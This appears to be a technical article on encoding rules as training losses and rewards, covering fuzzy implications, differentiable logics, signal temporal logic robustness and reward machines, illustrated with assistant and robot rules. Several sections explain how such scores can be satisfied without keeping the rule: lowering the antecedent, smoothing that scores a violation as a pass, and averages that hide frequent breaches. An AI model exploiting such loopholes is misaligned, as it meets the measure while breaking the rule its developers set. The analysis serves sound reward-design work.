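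This can happen only if the model learns the antecedent. If people have already labelled the request, the choice of implication makes no difference to training, because all five formulas reduce to *c* when the label is private (*a* = 1) and give a score of 1 and no gradient when it is not. A fixed estimate from a separate classifier, such as 0.8, also keeps the antecedent from changing, but under Łukasiewicz, Goguen and Gödel, training stops once *decline* reaches 0.8. Treating the model's own current estimate as a constant is less safe, because an update meant for *decline* can still change parameters that *private* depends on.

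When a language model learns from rewards on sampled answers, the antecedent of Rule A is a fact about the prompt, so the answer can't change it. (An agent that acts in the world can sometimes make an antecedent false by its actions, which is a separate problem.)

### The raven imbalance

Lowering the antecedent is often the right correction. Take the rule "all ravens are black" and a classifier that reports a raven that isn't black. *Analyzing Differentiable Fuzzy Implications* (2020), a companion paper by the same researchers, lists four possible explanations. The object may be a black raven, so the score for "black" should go up. It may not be a raven, so the score for "raven" should go down. The classifier may be wrong about both, or the bird may be a real exception to the rule. Lowering "raven" is most likely to be correct, because the world contains far more things that are neither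 black nor ravens than ravens.

The paper connects this to the raven paradox, which the philosopher Carl Hempel discussed in 1945. "Ravens are black" is logically equivalent to "things that aren't black aren't ravens", so a green apple seems to be evidence that ravens are black. Fuzzy scores have the same peculiarity. An assistant that discloses one address gets the same score on Rule A whether it also answers 1,000 requests for cake recipes or declines 1,000 private requests.

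The imbalance also affects the gradient. Suppose 96 of 100 requests are harmless, and the model gives both propositions 0.01 on each of those and 0.8 and 0.3 on each of the other four. With the Reichenbach loss, about 93% of the total gradient with respect to the outputs goes into lowering *private*, mostly on requests that the model already rates as harmless. If each output comes from a sigmoid, a common final step that maps any number into the range from 0 to 1, the chain rule multiplies its gradient by p(1 − p), and the share falls to about 56%.

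Van Krieken and colleagues tested the implications on the MNIST digits, with labels for only 1% of the images. The other images contributed through rules such as "if x and y are both zeros, they show the same digit" and "if x is a zero and y shows the same digit, y is a zero". The table gives the share of the gradient that went to consequents, and how much of the gradient on each side pushed in the right direction:

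| Implication | Share on consequents | Right, consequents | Right, antecedents | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None, labels only | – | – | – | 95.2% |
| Reichenbach | 9% | 73% | 98% | 96.3% |
| Łukasiewicz | 50% | 7% | 93% | 96.0% |
| Kleene–Dienes | 8% | 82% | 98% | 95.7% |
| Goguen | 99% | 0% | 87% | 93.6% |
| Gödel | 100% | 5% | – | 90.5% |

The gradients of the Gödel and Łukasiewicz implications differ only in that Gödel never lowers the antecedent. Because of this difference, the network trained with Gödel scored 5.5 percentage points lower and did worse than one trained with no rules. But the high figures for antecedents are less impressive than they look, because two random digits are both zeros only 1% of the time. Lowering "both are zeros" blindly would be right in 99% of cases.

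This is also why the result doesn't transfer well to Rule A. Accuracy on digits gives every image equal weight. A model that lowered *private* on all 100 requests above would be right about 96 of them and wrong about the four the rule was written for. Developers who let a model learn the antecedent of a prohibition should therefore also train it on labelled private requests, and compare how many of those it recognises before and after adding the rule.

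Van Krieken and colleagues propose a new family, sigmoidal implications, to reduce the imbalance. They pass the score of an existing implication through an S-shaped curve that still runs from 0 to 1:

new score = [ (1 + e^(s/2)) · σ(s · (old score − ½)) − 1 ] / (e^(s/2) − 1)

Here σ is the sigmoid function and s sets how steep the curve is. At s = 9, the value used in the experiments, the slope is 2.3 where the old score is 0.5, but only 0.1 where it is 1, so requests that already satisfy the rule contribute much less to training. With the usual optimiser, the sigmoidal version of Reichenbach matched the original's accuracy of 96.3%. With plain gradient descent, it reached 97.3% and outperformed the original. But the curve multiplies both gradients of a request by the same factor, so for the request at 0.8 and 0.3, training still lowers *private* nearly as strongly as it raises *decline*.

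### Which inputs "and" and "or" change

A developer with several rules usually wants the model to follow all of them, so "and" decides how training divides its effort. Suppose Rule A has a truth of 0.44 and Rule B has 0.70:

| "And" | Formula | Score | Gradient of score, Rule A | Gradient of score, Rule B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum (Gödel) | min(a, b) | 0.44 | 1 | 0 |
| Product | ab | 0.31 | 0.70 | 0.44 |
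| Łukasiewicz | max(0, a + b − 1) | 0.14 | 1 | 1 |

When "and" is computed as the minimum, the gradient improves only the least satisfied rule, and it can switch back and forth between rules. For the formula "(a or b) and (not a or c)", with the maximum used for "or", van Krieken and colleagues found that gradient ascent made the formula fully true from only 88.8% of random starting points. From some of the others, it repeatedly raised *a* to just above 0.5 and then lowered it again.

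The Łukasiewicz "and" gives both rules a full gradient only if their truth values add up to more than 1. If Rule B fell to 0.50, the score would be 0 and neither rule would get any gradient. The problem quickly gets worse as rules are added. With ten rules, the average truth value must be above 0.9. If the ten values are random, this happens about once in 3.6 million cases.

When "and" is computed as a product, the gradient for each rule equals the truth value of the other. Two rules at 0.1 each therefore get a gradient of only 0.1, although both need a lot of improvement. Taking the logarithm solves this because −ln(ab) = −ln a − ln b, so a rule at 0.1 gets a gradient of size 10 regardless of the other's truth value. Semantic loss also splits into a separate term for each rule when the rules share no propositions.

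The choice of "or" affects which alternative the model learns. Suppose a revised Rule A lets the assistant either decline or answer with the private details removed, and the model gives these options values of 0.3 and 0.2. If "or" is the maximum, only declining improves, because it started with the higher value. The product version, a + b − ab, gives gradients of 0.8 and 0.7, so both improve. The Łukasiewicz version, min(1, a + b), raises both equally and stops at 0.55 and 0.45, where the formula counts as fully true. If these numbers are independent probabilities, the assistant would still do neither about a quarter of the time.

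How well an operator works can depend on the operators used with it. In another MNIST test, with rules about pairs of digits that add up to 9, van Krieken and colleagues changed only "and" and "or" and kept the other operators fixed. The Łukasiewicz pair reached 97.0% accuracy and the product pair 20.3%, but accuracy was 96.1% when every operator came from product logic. Their best results, up to 98.0%, came from mixing operators of different logics. A mixed set no longer guarantees that logically equivalent formulas get equal scores, so the wording of a rule affects training even more than in a single fuzzy logic.

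### What we might want from "and"

Researchers have named several properties that a good translation of logic into numbers should have.

A logic is sound if every formula it scores as "true" is true in ordinary logic and every formula it scores as "false" is false. Łukasiewicz logic isn't sound. *Taming Differentiable Logics with Coq Formalisation* (Affeldt, Bruni and colleagues, 2024) gives equations a degree of truth according to how nearly they hold, so "1 = 2" gets 2/3. "1 = 2 or 1 = 2" then gets min(1, 2/3 + 2/3), which is 1, so a false statement counts as fully true.

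Idempotence means that "p and p" has the same score as "p". The product isn't idempotent, since 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49. Associativity means that "(p and q) and r" has the same score as "p and (q and r)". Smoothness means that the gradient changes without jumps. The minimum isn't smooth, because its gradient switches from one input to the other when the other becomes smaller.

*On Robustness Metrics for Learning STL Tasks* (Varnai and Dimarogonas, 2020) introduced a property of "and" called shadow-lifting. If ten requirements all score 0.3 and the model improves nine of them, an "and" that takes the minimum still gives 0.3, as if the tenth requirement cast a shadow over the others. An "and" has the shadow-lifting property if, whenever all its inputs are equal and nonzero, raising any one of them raises the total. Formally, the partial derivative with respect to each input is positive at such points.

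### Why no "and" has everything

Varnai and Dimarogonas argue that shadow-lifting rules out associativity, but their argument also needs idempotence. Consider two sets of three scores, where ε is a small positive number:

- 1, 1 and 1 + ε
- 1, 1 + ε and 1 + ε

If "and" is associative, we may combine any two neighbouring scores first. If it is also idempotent, the two 1s in (1, 1, 1 + ε) combine to 1, and the two copies of 1 + ε in (1, 1 + ε, 1 + ε) combine to 1 + ε. Both sets reduce to 1 and 1 + ε, so they must get the same total. But with shadow-lifting, the second set should get a higher total because it has one more improved score. This last step assumes that "and" is smooth near the point where all three scores are equal. Under that assumption, no "and" can be associative, idempotent and shadow-lifting.

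Any two of the three properties are compatible. The minimum is idempotent and associative, and the product is associative and shadow-lifting. Varnai and Dimarogonas designed an "and" that is idempotent and shadow-lifting. They built it for signal temporal logic (STL), where a positive score means that a run satisfies the formula and a negative score means that it doesn't. With *m* for the lowest of the scores sᵢ, and dᵢ = (sᵢ − m)/m, the total is:

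if m > 0: Σ sᵢ · e^(−ν·dᵢ) / Σ e^(−ν·dᵢ)

if m < 0: Σ m · e^(dᵢ) · e^(ν·dᵢ) / Σ e^(ν·dᵢ)

If m is 0, the total is 0. Both formulas are weighted averages in which the lowest score gets the most weight. A larger ν brings the result closer to the minimum.

The drawback is that the result depends on how the scores are grouped. At ν = 3, the value used in the experiments, the scores 1, 1 and 2 give 1.047 if we combine the two 1s first and 1.022 if we combine the last two scores first. A developer who sorts rules into chapters, scores each chapter and then combines the chapter scores would get a different loss from one who uses a single list.

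Worse, raising one requirement's score can lower the total. Suppose one requirement is stuck at −1. Raising another from −1 to −0.6 lifts the total from −1 to about −0.92, but raising it further to 1, so that the model satisfies it, brings the total back to nearly −1. Varnai and Dimarogonas show that every "and" with their full list of desirable properties must behave like this. One of these properties is scale-invariance, which means that multiplying every score by the same positive number multiplies the total by that number too. Together with the other properties, it forces the total back towards the lowest score when the other scores grow very large.

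Varnai and Dimarogonas also prove that no "and" can be sound, idempotent and smooth everywhere. If one input is 0 and the other is positive, soundness and continuity require the output to be 0. Raising only one input from two zeros therefore leaves the output at 0, so both partial derivatives there are 0. If "and" were smooth at that point, raising both inputs by a tiny ε would change the output by much less than ε, but idempotence requires it to rise by exactly ε. Varnai and Dimarogonas therefore require smoothness only where a single input is the lowest, and their own "and" meets this weaker condition.

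The experiment used a simulated robot that had to keep returning to two nearby regions, with 25 runs for each setting. Successful runs with the new "and" reached a satisfactory path 20–25% sooner than those with the minimum. But when the learning algorithm had no guidance about where to go first, only 60% of runs with the new "and" found a feasible path, compared with 84% for the minimum. With even weak guidance, every run succeeded. One robot task is not much evidence, but it suggests that a more informative gradient can also lead a learner to the wrong solution.

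### DL2, fuzzy logics and the STL-based logic

DL2, short for "Deep Learning with Differentiable Logics", gives each comparison between numbers a penalty equal to the amount by which it fails, or 0 if it holds. "And" adds the penalties and "or" multiplies them, so an "or" rule has no penalty if any alternative holds. Suppose an assistant may delete at most 10 files and send at most 2 messages, but it deletes 13 and sends 4. The penalties are 3 and 2, which add up to 5. If the rule required only one of the two limits to hold, the penalty would be their product, 6.

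DL2 has no general "not". *Logic of Differentiable Logics* (Ślusarz, Komendantskaya and colleagues, 2023) points out that DL2's range of values, from 0 to infinity, severely restricts how it can translate negation. The designer has to move each "not" down to the comparisons, so that "not at most 10" becomes "more than 10". Rule A might become "*private* is at most 0.5, or *decline* is at least 0.5". If *private* is 0.8 and *decline* is 0.3, the two penalties are 0.3 and 0.2, and DL2 multiplies them to get a penalty of 0.06 for the whole rule. The gradients are 0.2 for *private* and −0.3 for *decline*, so training with DL2 also lowers the antecedent, *private*.

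Affeldt and colleagues checked the properties of these logics with Coq, a program that accepts a proof only if every step follows. Affeldt, Bruni and colleagues (2026) extended the work in *A Foundation for Differentiable Logics using Dependent Type Theory*. Together, the two papers give this comparison:

| Logic | Scores | "And" | Sound | Idempotent | Associative | Shadow-lifting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
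| Gödel | 0 to 1 | minimum | yes | yes | yes | no |
| Łukasiewicz | 0 to 1 | max(0, a + b − 1) | no | no | yes | no |
| Product | 0 to 1 | product | yes | no | yes | yes |
| DL2 | penalty, 0 if true | sum | without "not" | no | yes | yes |
| STL-based | negative if false | weighted average | without "not" | yes | no | yes |

In the STL-based logic, "not" reverses the sign of the score, and a score of 0 counts as true. The statement "3 = 3" scores 0, so "not 3 = 3" also scores 0 and counts as true. Excluding 0 would avoid this contradiction but leave a gap in the range, where the score has no gradient.

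The machine checking exposed an error in earlier work by some of the same researchers, who had assumed that a generalisation of Łukasiewicz logic was sound because other fuzzy logics are. It also showed that Varnai and Dimarogonas had proved shadow-lifting for only one of the two cases in their formula, and Affeldt and colleagues proved the other. The 2026 paper adds a proof that the STL-based "and" turns into the minimum as ν grows without limit. In that limit it is associative but loses shadow-lifting, as the incompatibility result requires.

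Affeldt and colleagues consider product logic and DL2 the most promising for combining a workable theory of proof with useful gradients. Neither is idempotent, meaning that "A and A" is not treated the same as "A". This matters for written rulebooks, which often repeat rules. If a company's handbook states Rule A in three places and someone translates each one, the rule gets three times the gradient under DL2 or under product logic with a logarithm. Exact duplicates are easy to remove before training, but two rules that only partly overlap will still count their common part twice.

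## Signal temporal logic, or rewarding the margin by which a rule is kept

Signal temporal logic (STL), a logic for measured quantities and time limits, gives each formula a robustness, the margin by which a run satisfies it (positive) or violates it (negative). Under the rule "always stay at least 2 metres from people", a run in which the robot comes no closer than 2.5 metres has a robustness of 0.5 metres, and one in which it comes as close as 1.8 metres has a robustness of −0.2 metres. These margins are easier to interpret than a degree of truth such as 0.8, which has no unit.

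### How to compute robustness

The basic statements of STL compare a measurement with a limit, as in "distance ≥ 2". Connectives join them in the usual way, and a temporal operator can have a time window, such as "eventually, between second 33 and second 35". The robustness of a formula follows from the robustness of its parts:

| Formula | Robustness |
|---|---|
| distance ≥ 2 | distance − 2 |
| not A | robustness of A with the sign reversed |
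| A and B | the lower of the two |
| A or B | the higher of the two |
| always A | the lowest value of A in the window |
| eventually A | the highest value of A in the window |
| A until B | for each moment in the window, the lower of B at that moment and the lowest A up to then; the highest of these results |

Suppose the robot measures distances of 3.0, 2.5, 1.8 and 2.6 metres. The margins are 1.0, 0.5, −0.2 and 0.6. The robustness of an "always" rule is its lowest margin, here −0.2, so the robot has broken the rule.

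The sign of the robustness shows whether the formula is true or false. Its size shows how far the measurements could change without changing that result, as Aksaray, Jones and colleagues (2016) explain in *Q-Learning for Robust Satisfaction of Signal Temporal Logic Specifications*. If the robot's closest reading had been 2.4 metres, the robustness would be 0.4, and sensor errors smaller than 40 centimetres couldn't have hidden a breach.

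These rules are short, but published versions contain mistakes. *Reward Machines for Signal Temporal Logic* (Bozkurt, Zhang and Motai, 2026) prints "and" as a maximum instead of a minimum. Under that formula, a robot that keeps its distance but drives far too fast would satisfy "keep your distance and obey the speed limit". The reward for the paper's comparison methods came from an existing software library, so the misprint probably didn't affect it. *Tractable Reinforcement Learning for Full Class of Signal Temporal Logic Specifications* (Jagabathula, Sangeerth and Jagtap, 2026) correctly gives "and" as a minimum but swaps A and B in the robustness of "until".

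### Only the worst moment counts

Suppose training moves the robot 5 metres away from people at the first, second and fourth readings. The robustness is still −0.2, because the third reading is still 1.8 metres. Increasing that reading to 1.9 metres raises the robustness to −0.1. The gradient of the robustness is therefore 1 for the worst reading and 0 for all the others.

This fits the meaning of "always" better than the averages in logic tensor networks, where many good cases can make up for a bad one. But robustness doesn't depend on how many times the rule is broken. Once the robot has come as close as 1.8 metres to someone, coming that close a hundred more times doesn't lower its score.

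The minimum also hides progress on every requirement except the least satisfied one, the problem that shadow-lifting addresses. Li, Vasile and Belta (2016), in *Reinforcement Learning With Temporal Logic Rewards*, consider this an advantage because the agent works on whatever currently limits its reward. That helps only if the agent can find a way to improve the worst moment.

### Smoothing can turn a violation into a pass

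The minimum and maximum have jumps in their gradients, so many systems replace them with smooth functions. *STLCG++* (2025), a paper on using STL in gradient-based training, gives the two usual choices for a smooth maximum of values x₁ to xₙ:

log-sum-exp: (1/β) · log Σ e^(βxᵢ)

weighted mean: Σ xᵢ · e^(βxᵢ) / Σ e^(βxᵢ)

Negating the values, taking their smooth maximum and negating the result gives a smooth minimum. The sharpness β determines how closely the smooth maximum follows the exact one. Developers often start with a low sharpness and raise it during training.

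A smoothed score may have the wrong sign. Take "the robot is in the left bay, or it is in the right bay", and suppose it is 0.1 metres outside both. The exact robustness is −0.1. With a sharpness of 5, log-sum-exp gives −0.1 + (log 2)/5 = +0.04, so the violated formula counts as satisfied. Here are both functions on this formula and on the four distance readings:

| Smoothing and sharpness | "Always", exact value −0.2 | "Or", exact value −0.1 |
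|---|---|---|
| Log-sum-exp, 1 | −1.01 | +0.59 |
| Log-sum-exp, 5 | −0.21 | +0.04 |
| Weighted mean, 1 | +0.28 | −0.10 |
| Weighted mean, 5 | −0.16 | −0.10 |

Log-sum-exp makes "and" and "always" too strict, and "or" and "eventually" too permissive. The weighted mean has the opposite errors. A designer can therefore get a sound score, one that is never positive for a violated formula, by using log-sum-exp for every minimum and the weighted mean for every maximum. Negation can break this guarantee, because reversing the sign of an underestimate produces an overestimate. *Specification-Aware Sparse Differentiation* (2026), a paper on planning with STL, avoids this by rewriting the formula before smoothing so that "not" applies only to individual measurements.

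The error of log-sum-exp also grows with the number of values. *ScanSTL* (2026) notes that it overshoots the exact maximum by at most log(n)/β for n values at sharpness β, so an "eventually" over 1,000 time steps can be 1.38 too high at a sharpness of 5. *SparseMax-∂STL* (Damera, Matheu and colleagues, 2026) shows that "until" is especially prone to this error. In its example, a robot arm must stay out of the zone a person reaches into until it has picked up a part. Suppose the arm enters the zone by 2 centimetres, then picks up the part and holds it for 100 time steps. "Until" could be fulfilled at any of those steps, and the earlier breach gives them all the same robustness, −0.02. Even at a sharpness of 50, log-sum-exp over 100 equal values adds 0.09, so the result is +0.07 even though the arm broke the rule.

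Subtracting the largest possible error from log-sum-exp makes the approximation sound, but its gradient is still spread over every time step. Damera and colleagues lengthened the task from 10 to 80 seconds in a simulation of the arm beside a person. The share of the gradient on the violating steps fell from 0.22 to 0.04, so most of the gradient fell on steps where the arm was not breaking the rule.

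Their own method, based on a function called sparsemax, gives zero weight to every value beyond a threshold that it computes from the data. With its smoothing parameter γ set to 1, it puts 83% of the weight on the worst of the four distance readings, 13% and 3% on the next two, and none on the safest. The resulting score is −0.22, slightly below the exact −0.2. The error of each minimum or maximum is at most γ/2, however many time steps there are, and it always makes the score stricter. In the arm simulation, the method kept all the weight on the violating steps at every length. On a simulated vehicle, an optimiser constrained by ordinary log-sum-exp returned a route that broke the rule, while one constrained by the sparsemax score returned a route that kept it with the required margin.

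The guarantee covers only the moments when the system takes measurements. A robot that moves at 2 metres per second and measures once a second could get as much as a metre closer to someone between two readings than it was at either one.

### Robustness depends on the whole run

Most reinforcement-learning methods assume that the reward at each step depends only on the current situation and action, but robustness depends on the whole run. Suppose the robot is 2.6 metres from a person halfway through a run. If it came within 1.8 metres earlier, its final score can't be higher than −0.2, and it loses nothing by coming that close again. If it has kept its distance so far, coming that close would turn a pass into a failure. Many learning methods estimate the future reward from the current position, and a single estimate can't be right for both histories. Bozkurt and colleagues warn that this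 can cause poor performance and even make learning diverge.

Deadlines cause a similar problem. Aksaray and colleagues use the example of an agent that must visit a region before time runs out. With one step left it should head straight there, but at the start it can safely move away first. The best action depends on the time remaining and on whether the agent has already visited the region.

The exact robustness of an unfinished run may also be unknown. Gómez Ruiz, Dang and Donzé (2026), in *On Tackling Complex Tasks with Reward Machines and Signal Temporal Logics*, use an interval that contains every value still possible. After readings of 3.0 and 2.5 metres, the robustness of "always stay 2 metres away" can be anything up to 0.5. If the next reading is 1.8 metres, the robustness can be at most −0.2, so later readings cannot undo the breach. They point out that a formula about a whole run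 gives little information partway through, and they prefer formulas that cover short time windows to guide an agent during training.

The simplest solution is to give a single reward at the end of each run. Li and colleagues did this in an early experiment that taught a Baxter robot to put bread in a toaster. *Robust Satisfaction of Temporal Logic Specifications via Reinforcement Learning* had already applied STL to systems with unknown dynamics in 2015. Li and colleagues designed a related logic without compulsory time limits and used its robustness as the reward. Their formula required the robot to avoid the table and the toaster, reach the slot, keep its gripper closed until it got there and open it afterwards.

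The trained robot succeeded in all 10 test trials, though a robot that fails one time in five would still have about an 11% chance of doing so. A robot trained with a hand-made reward never learned when to open the gripper, even though the researchers had tuned that reward's weights. In simulation, a well-tuned hand-made reward did about as well as robustness on a simple reaching task, but much worse when the arm had to visit three places in order. The researchers compared the methods by their robustness, which favours the method trained on it.

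### Giving the agent what it needs to know

A reward given only at the end of a run does not show which step caused a failure. Rewarding individual steps correctly requires giving the agent some information about the past, and researchers have tried several ways to do this.

Aksaray and colleagues used an agent that moved around a 4×4 grid and had to visit two cells every few steps, so they defined its state as its last three positions instead of only its current one. This increased the number of states from 16 to 676. The number grows very quickly with longer time windows, although a neural network can take a long history as input without listing every state.

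But longer histories don't necessarily solve the learning problem. Bozkurt and colleagues trained agents on five simulated control tasks with robustness as the reward, giving some the last 5, 50 or 500 measurements and others a recurrent network, which learns what to remember. The rule was to visit a region on the right and then one on the left without leaving the safe area. Performance dropped substantially when the rule also required the agent to return to the centre within 30 steps of each visit. Agents trained with a reward machine built from the formula learned to satisfy the longer rule in nearly all runs.

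Restricting the formulas can reduce the memory an agent needs. For "visit the charger every 3 minutes", it needs only a timer that restarts at each visit, not a record of its positions. *Tractable Reinforcement Learning of Signal Temporal Logic Objectives* (2020) and similar papers add a few such variables, but their methods support only limited nesting of temporal operators.

Adalat and Belardinelli (2025), in *Expressive Temporal Specifications for Reward Monitoring*, store running minimums and maximums instead. For "always stay 2 metres away", they only need to store the lowest margin so far. Their logic has values between 0 and 1 and no time windows, which is why it needs so little memory. With a 30-second window, old readings would expire, so the system would also have to store the next-lowest margin. If a run breaks a safety rule, their reward stays at zero or a fixed negative value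 from then on. The agent can't make up for a breach later, but it also has no reason to limit further harm.

Reward shaping gives the agent intermediate targets. In the funnel-based version that Jagabathula and colleagues describe, the robustness must stay within limits that tighten over time. For example, the agent might start 5 metres from its goal, then have to be within 2 metres, and finally have to reach it by the deadline. This method needs no stored history but covers only part of STL.

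### Spatiotemporal tubes

Jagabathula and colleagues replace the formula with a moving region, called a spatiotemporal tube. A separate program first computes a region for each moment, such that any run that stays inside satisfies the whole formula. For a round tube with centre c(t) and radius r(t), an agent at position x gets this reward:

reward at time t = k · (r(t) − distance from x to c(t))

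Here k is a positive constant. The agent needs only its current state and the time, because the tube already contains the deadlines and the order of the tasks. The method covers all of STL, provided someone can find a suitable tube.

The researchers tested the method on three systems. A wheeled robot had to stay in one area from second 15 to second 20 and reach another between seconds 33 and 35, while avoiding obstacles. Computing its tube took about a minute and training took about an hour. A cart balancing a pole needed about 25 seconds for the tube and 15 minutes of training, and a simulated spacecraft needed 0.91 seconds and 15 minutes. An earlier controller that also used tubes needed no training for the spacecraft but exceeded the motors' limits. They show successful trajectories but don't report how often the trained policies satisfied their formulas.

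The cart briefly left its tube during one of the tasks. Jagabathula and colleagues note that it recovered, but acknowledge that even a short exit could cause a collision and that their method gives no hard guarantee. The tube preserves the meaning of "always" by setting limits at every time step, but the reward still allows exits because training adds up the rewards from all steps. If k is 1, an agent can make up for going 0.2 metres outside the tube on one step by staying 0.01 metres closer to the centre on 20 others.

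For box-shaped tubes, the reward also adds the margins across dimensions. Suppose the tube covers cart positions between 4 and 5 metres along the track and pole angles within 15° (0.26 radians) of vertical. If both margins have equal weight, a cart at 5.2 metres with a perfectly upright pole gets −0.2 + 0.26 = +0.06, so the agent earns a positive reward while it is outside the tube.

A tube also represents only one way of following the rule. If a spacecraft may pass through either of two regions, the tube goes through only one, and training penalises the other route. The program computes the tube in advance, so the tube suits fixed obstacles much better than people who move around.

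### A high average margin can hide frequent violations

Suppose one policy has a robustness of +10 in 30% of runs and −1 in the other 70%, while another always has +0.5. The first averages 0.3 × 10 − 0.7 × 1 = 2.3, so training to maximise average robustness would favour it, even though it breaks the rule in most runs and the second policy never does. Bozkurt and colleagues therefore maximise the probability of satisfying the formula and use average robustness only for evaluation.

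Two experiments on small grids compared these objectives. Wang, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Synthesis of Temporally-Robust Policies for Signal Temporal Logic Tasks using Reinforcement Learning*, also required their agents to tolerate short delays. Each cell in the table gives the satisfaction rate, then the average robustness:

| Task | Trained for satisfaction | Trained for robustness |
|---|---|---|
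| Aksaray and colleagues, reach a region | 99.9%, 0.523 | 100%, 1.497 |
| Aksaray and colleagues, keep visiting two regions | 73.2%, 0.084 | 93.6%, 0.422 |
| Wang and colleagues, reach a region and stay | 96.7%, 0.994 | 95.7%, 1.274 |
| Wang and colleagues, keep visiting two regions | 64.8%, 0.043 | 65.7%, 0.079 |

In the second row, training for robustness produced many more satisfactory runs. Aksaray and colleagues explain that robustness gives partial credit for near misses, which helps the agent find a policy that works.

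But the agents in that row didn't train on average robustness. The learning algorithm needed a sum of rewards, so the researchers gave the agent −e^(−βr) at each step, where r is the robustness over the last few positions. They argue that maximising the average of this sum is equivalent to maximising the average smoothed robustness, because the logarithm is an increasing function. That is true for comparing two single runs, but not for comparing averages over many runs. With one step per run and β = 1, the policy that usually breaks the rule scores −1.90 and the one that always keeps it scores −0.61, so the order reverses. The experiments used β = 50, which punishes violations far more severely. The 93.6% is therefore good evidence for steep penalties on violations, but little evidence about maximising average robustness.

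For "eventually" formulas, the reward is e^(βr), which makes the problem worse. At β = 1, the unreliable policy scores about 6,608 and the reliable one 1.65. The exponential reward did no harm in the reaching task, perhaps because margins can't get very large on a small grid.

A developer can limit the problem by capping the reward. With a cap of +0.5, the unreliable policy averages −0.55 and the reliable one still gets 0.5. Varnai and Dimarogonas penalise only negative robustness, so extra margin adds no reward. Even then, a policy that breaks the rule by 0.01 in 70% of runs has a lower average penalty than one that breaks it by 1 in 1% of runs. Which policy is better depends on the rule. Many one-centimetre breaches of a two-metre safety distance may well be better than a rare collision. If the rule is a strict prohibition, the satisfaction rate matters more, and a developer has to measure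 it separately.

### Metres, degrees and seconds

Suppose a robot must stay at least 2 metres from people and finish within 60 seconds. It comes no closer than 2.5 metres and finishes in 40 seconds, so its margins are 0.5 and 20. "And" takes the smaller margin, 0.5, so training rewards the robot for keeping a greater distance. If the designer measures distance in centimetres, the margins become 50 and 20, and training rewards the robot for finishing sooner. The choice of unit changes what the robot learns, even though the robot satisfies the rule either way.

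Kapoor, Balakrishnan and Deshmukh (2020), in *Model-based Reinforcement Learning from Signal Temporal Logic Specifications*, used a formula of this kind for a cart with a pole. The cart had to stay within 0.1 units of the centre and the pole within 12° of vertical. The robustness can never exceed 0.1, the largest possible margin for the cart. If the angle is measured in degrees and the cart is at the centre, the angle doesn't affect the robustness until it passes 11.9°. If it is measured in radians, the limit is 0.209 and the angle starts to matter at about 6.3°. Their controller still balanced the pole for the full 200 steps in every test, so the units did little harm on this easy task.

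Li and colleagues faced the same problem with their toast robot, whose gripper position ran from 0 to 100. They rescaled it by hand to match the other measurements, and warned that otherwise the agent might put all its effort into one part of the task. Dividing each margin by its limit is a simple way to rescale, but it implies that being 1 metre too close to a person is as bad as being 30 seconds late. The designer has to decide whether that is acceptable.

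When a run misses a deadline in an STL formula, its robustness doesn't measure how late it was. If a robot must reach its dock within 60 seconds and arrives after 61, its robustness depends on how close it came to the dock, in metres, before the deadline. Wang and colleagues therefore also use time robustness, the number of time steps by which a run could shift without changing whether it satisfies the formula.

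Yes-or-no propositions have no natural margin. For example, the stricter version of Rule B is "if the assistant deletes a file, the user's confirmation must be at most 60 seconds old". A designer might give *delete* a value of +1 when it is true and −1 when it is false. The robustness at each step is then the larger of −*delete* and 60 minus the confirmation's age in seconds. If the assistant deletes a file 90 seconds after the confirmation, the two values are −1 and −30, so the robustness is −1. It would also be −1 if the confirmation were a week old. With values of ±1,000 for *delete*, the robustness would be −30 in the first case, reflecting that the confirmation is 30 seconds too old, but the rule provides no basis for choosing 1,000.

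## Reward machines for rules that depend on what happened before

A reward machine is a finite-state machine that reads the events of each step and gives rewards according to its current state. It can handle yes-or-no events, such as a deletion, without any margin. Toro Icarte and colleagues introduced the idea in 2018, arguing that someone has to program the reward function anyway, so there is little reason to hide its structure from the agent.

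### A machine for Rule B

To build a machine, a designer chooses a set of states and a starting state, then fills in a table that gives the next state and the reward for each event. Here is one for Rule B and a single file, starting in "unconfirmed":

| State | Event | Next state | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| unconfirmed | *confirm* | confirmed | 0 |
| unconfirmed | *delete* | breached | −1 |
| confirmed | *delete* | unconfirmed | +1 |
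| breached | anything | breached | 0 |

In all other cases the machine stays in its current state and gives a reward of 0. The +1 rewards the assistant for a deletion the user wanted. The machine goes back to "unconfirmed" after each deletion, so if someone restores the file, the assistant has to ask again before deleting it. Under the LTL formula for Rule B, the old confirmation still counted.

The table still has no row for a step where *confirm* and *delete* are both true. The formula ¬*delete* W *confirm* allows such a step, so a designer who wants the machine to match the formula must add a row for it.

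These are two runs through the machine:

| Step | Run 1: event | State after | Reward | Run 2: event | State after | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | – | unconfirmed | 0 | – | unconfirmed | 0 |
| 2 | *confirm* | confirmed | 0 | – | unconfirmed | 0 |
| 3 | *delete* | unconfirmed | +1 | *delete* | breached | −1 |
| 4 | – | unconfirmed | 0 | *confirm* | breached | 0 |

The confirmation in run 2 comes too late to change anything. The machine keeps the order of events exactly, without averaging or smoothing.

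At step 3, the folder looks the same in both runs and the assistant takes the same action, but the reward is +1 in one run and −1 in the other. As with robustness, a single estimate of the value of deleting can't be right for both histories. Adding the machine's state to what the agent observes solves this. "This folder, confirmed" and "this folder, unconfirmed" are then different situations, and the reward depends only on the current situation and action. Toro Icarte and colleagues show that the combined situations form an ordinary reinforcement-learning problem, so standard algorithms keep their convergence guarantees. The agent needs this extra input after training too, so the machine must keep running in deployment.

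With ten files, a single machine would need 1,025 states: one for each combination of confirmed and unconfirmed files, plus one for "breached". Gómez Ruiz and colleagues instead run several small machines side by side and use a weighted sum of their rewards. With equal weights, nine proper deletions would outweigh one breach, so the size of the breach penalty matters.

### Learning from what would have happened

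An agent that can read the machine can learn more from each step. Suppose the assistant deletes a file after a confirmation and earns +1. The table also gives a reward of −1 for the same deletion in the state "unconfirmed". Toro Icarte and colleagues call this counterfactual experience, and their method trains the agent on one such experience for every state of the machine. Under Rule B, the agent therefore also learns the penalty for an improper deletion from every proper one, without breaking the rule.

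The method assumes that the machine's state doesn't affect how the environment responds. It also needs a learning algorithm that can use experience from behaviour other than the agent's own, such as Q-learning, which estimates the long-term value of each action in each situation. A language-model agent would pose a further problem because it reads the conversation. The invented experience would pair a conversation containing a confirmation with the state "unconfirmed", which can't happen in a real run.

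The best-known experiment used a simulated two-legged robot, HalfCheetah, which had to run back and forth between two points as often as possible in 1,000 steps. With counterfactual experience, it completed 9 laps on average. A standard algorithm given only the machine's current state did no better than random, even after 30 million training steps. Another of the researchers' methods, which trains a separate policy for each transition of the machine, completed about 6 laps. Each policy was trained only to reach the next point as fast as possible, so the robot arrived at full speed and overshot.

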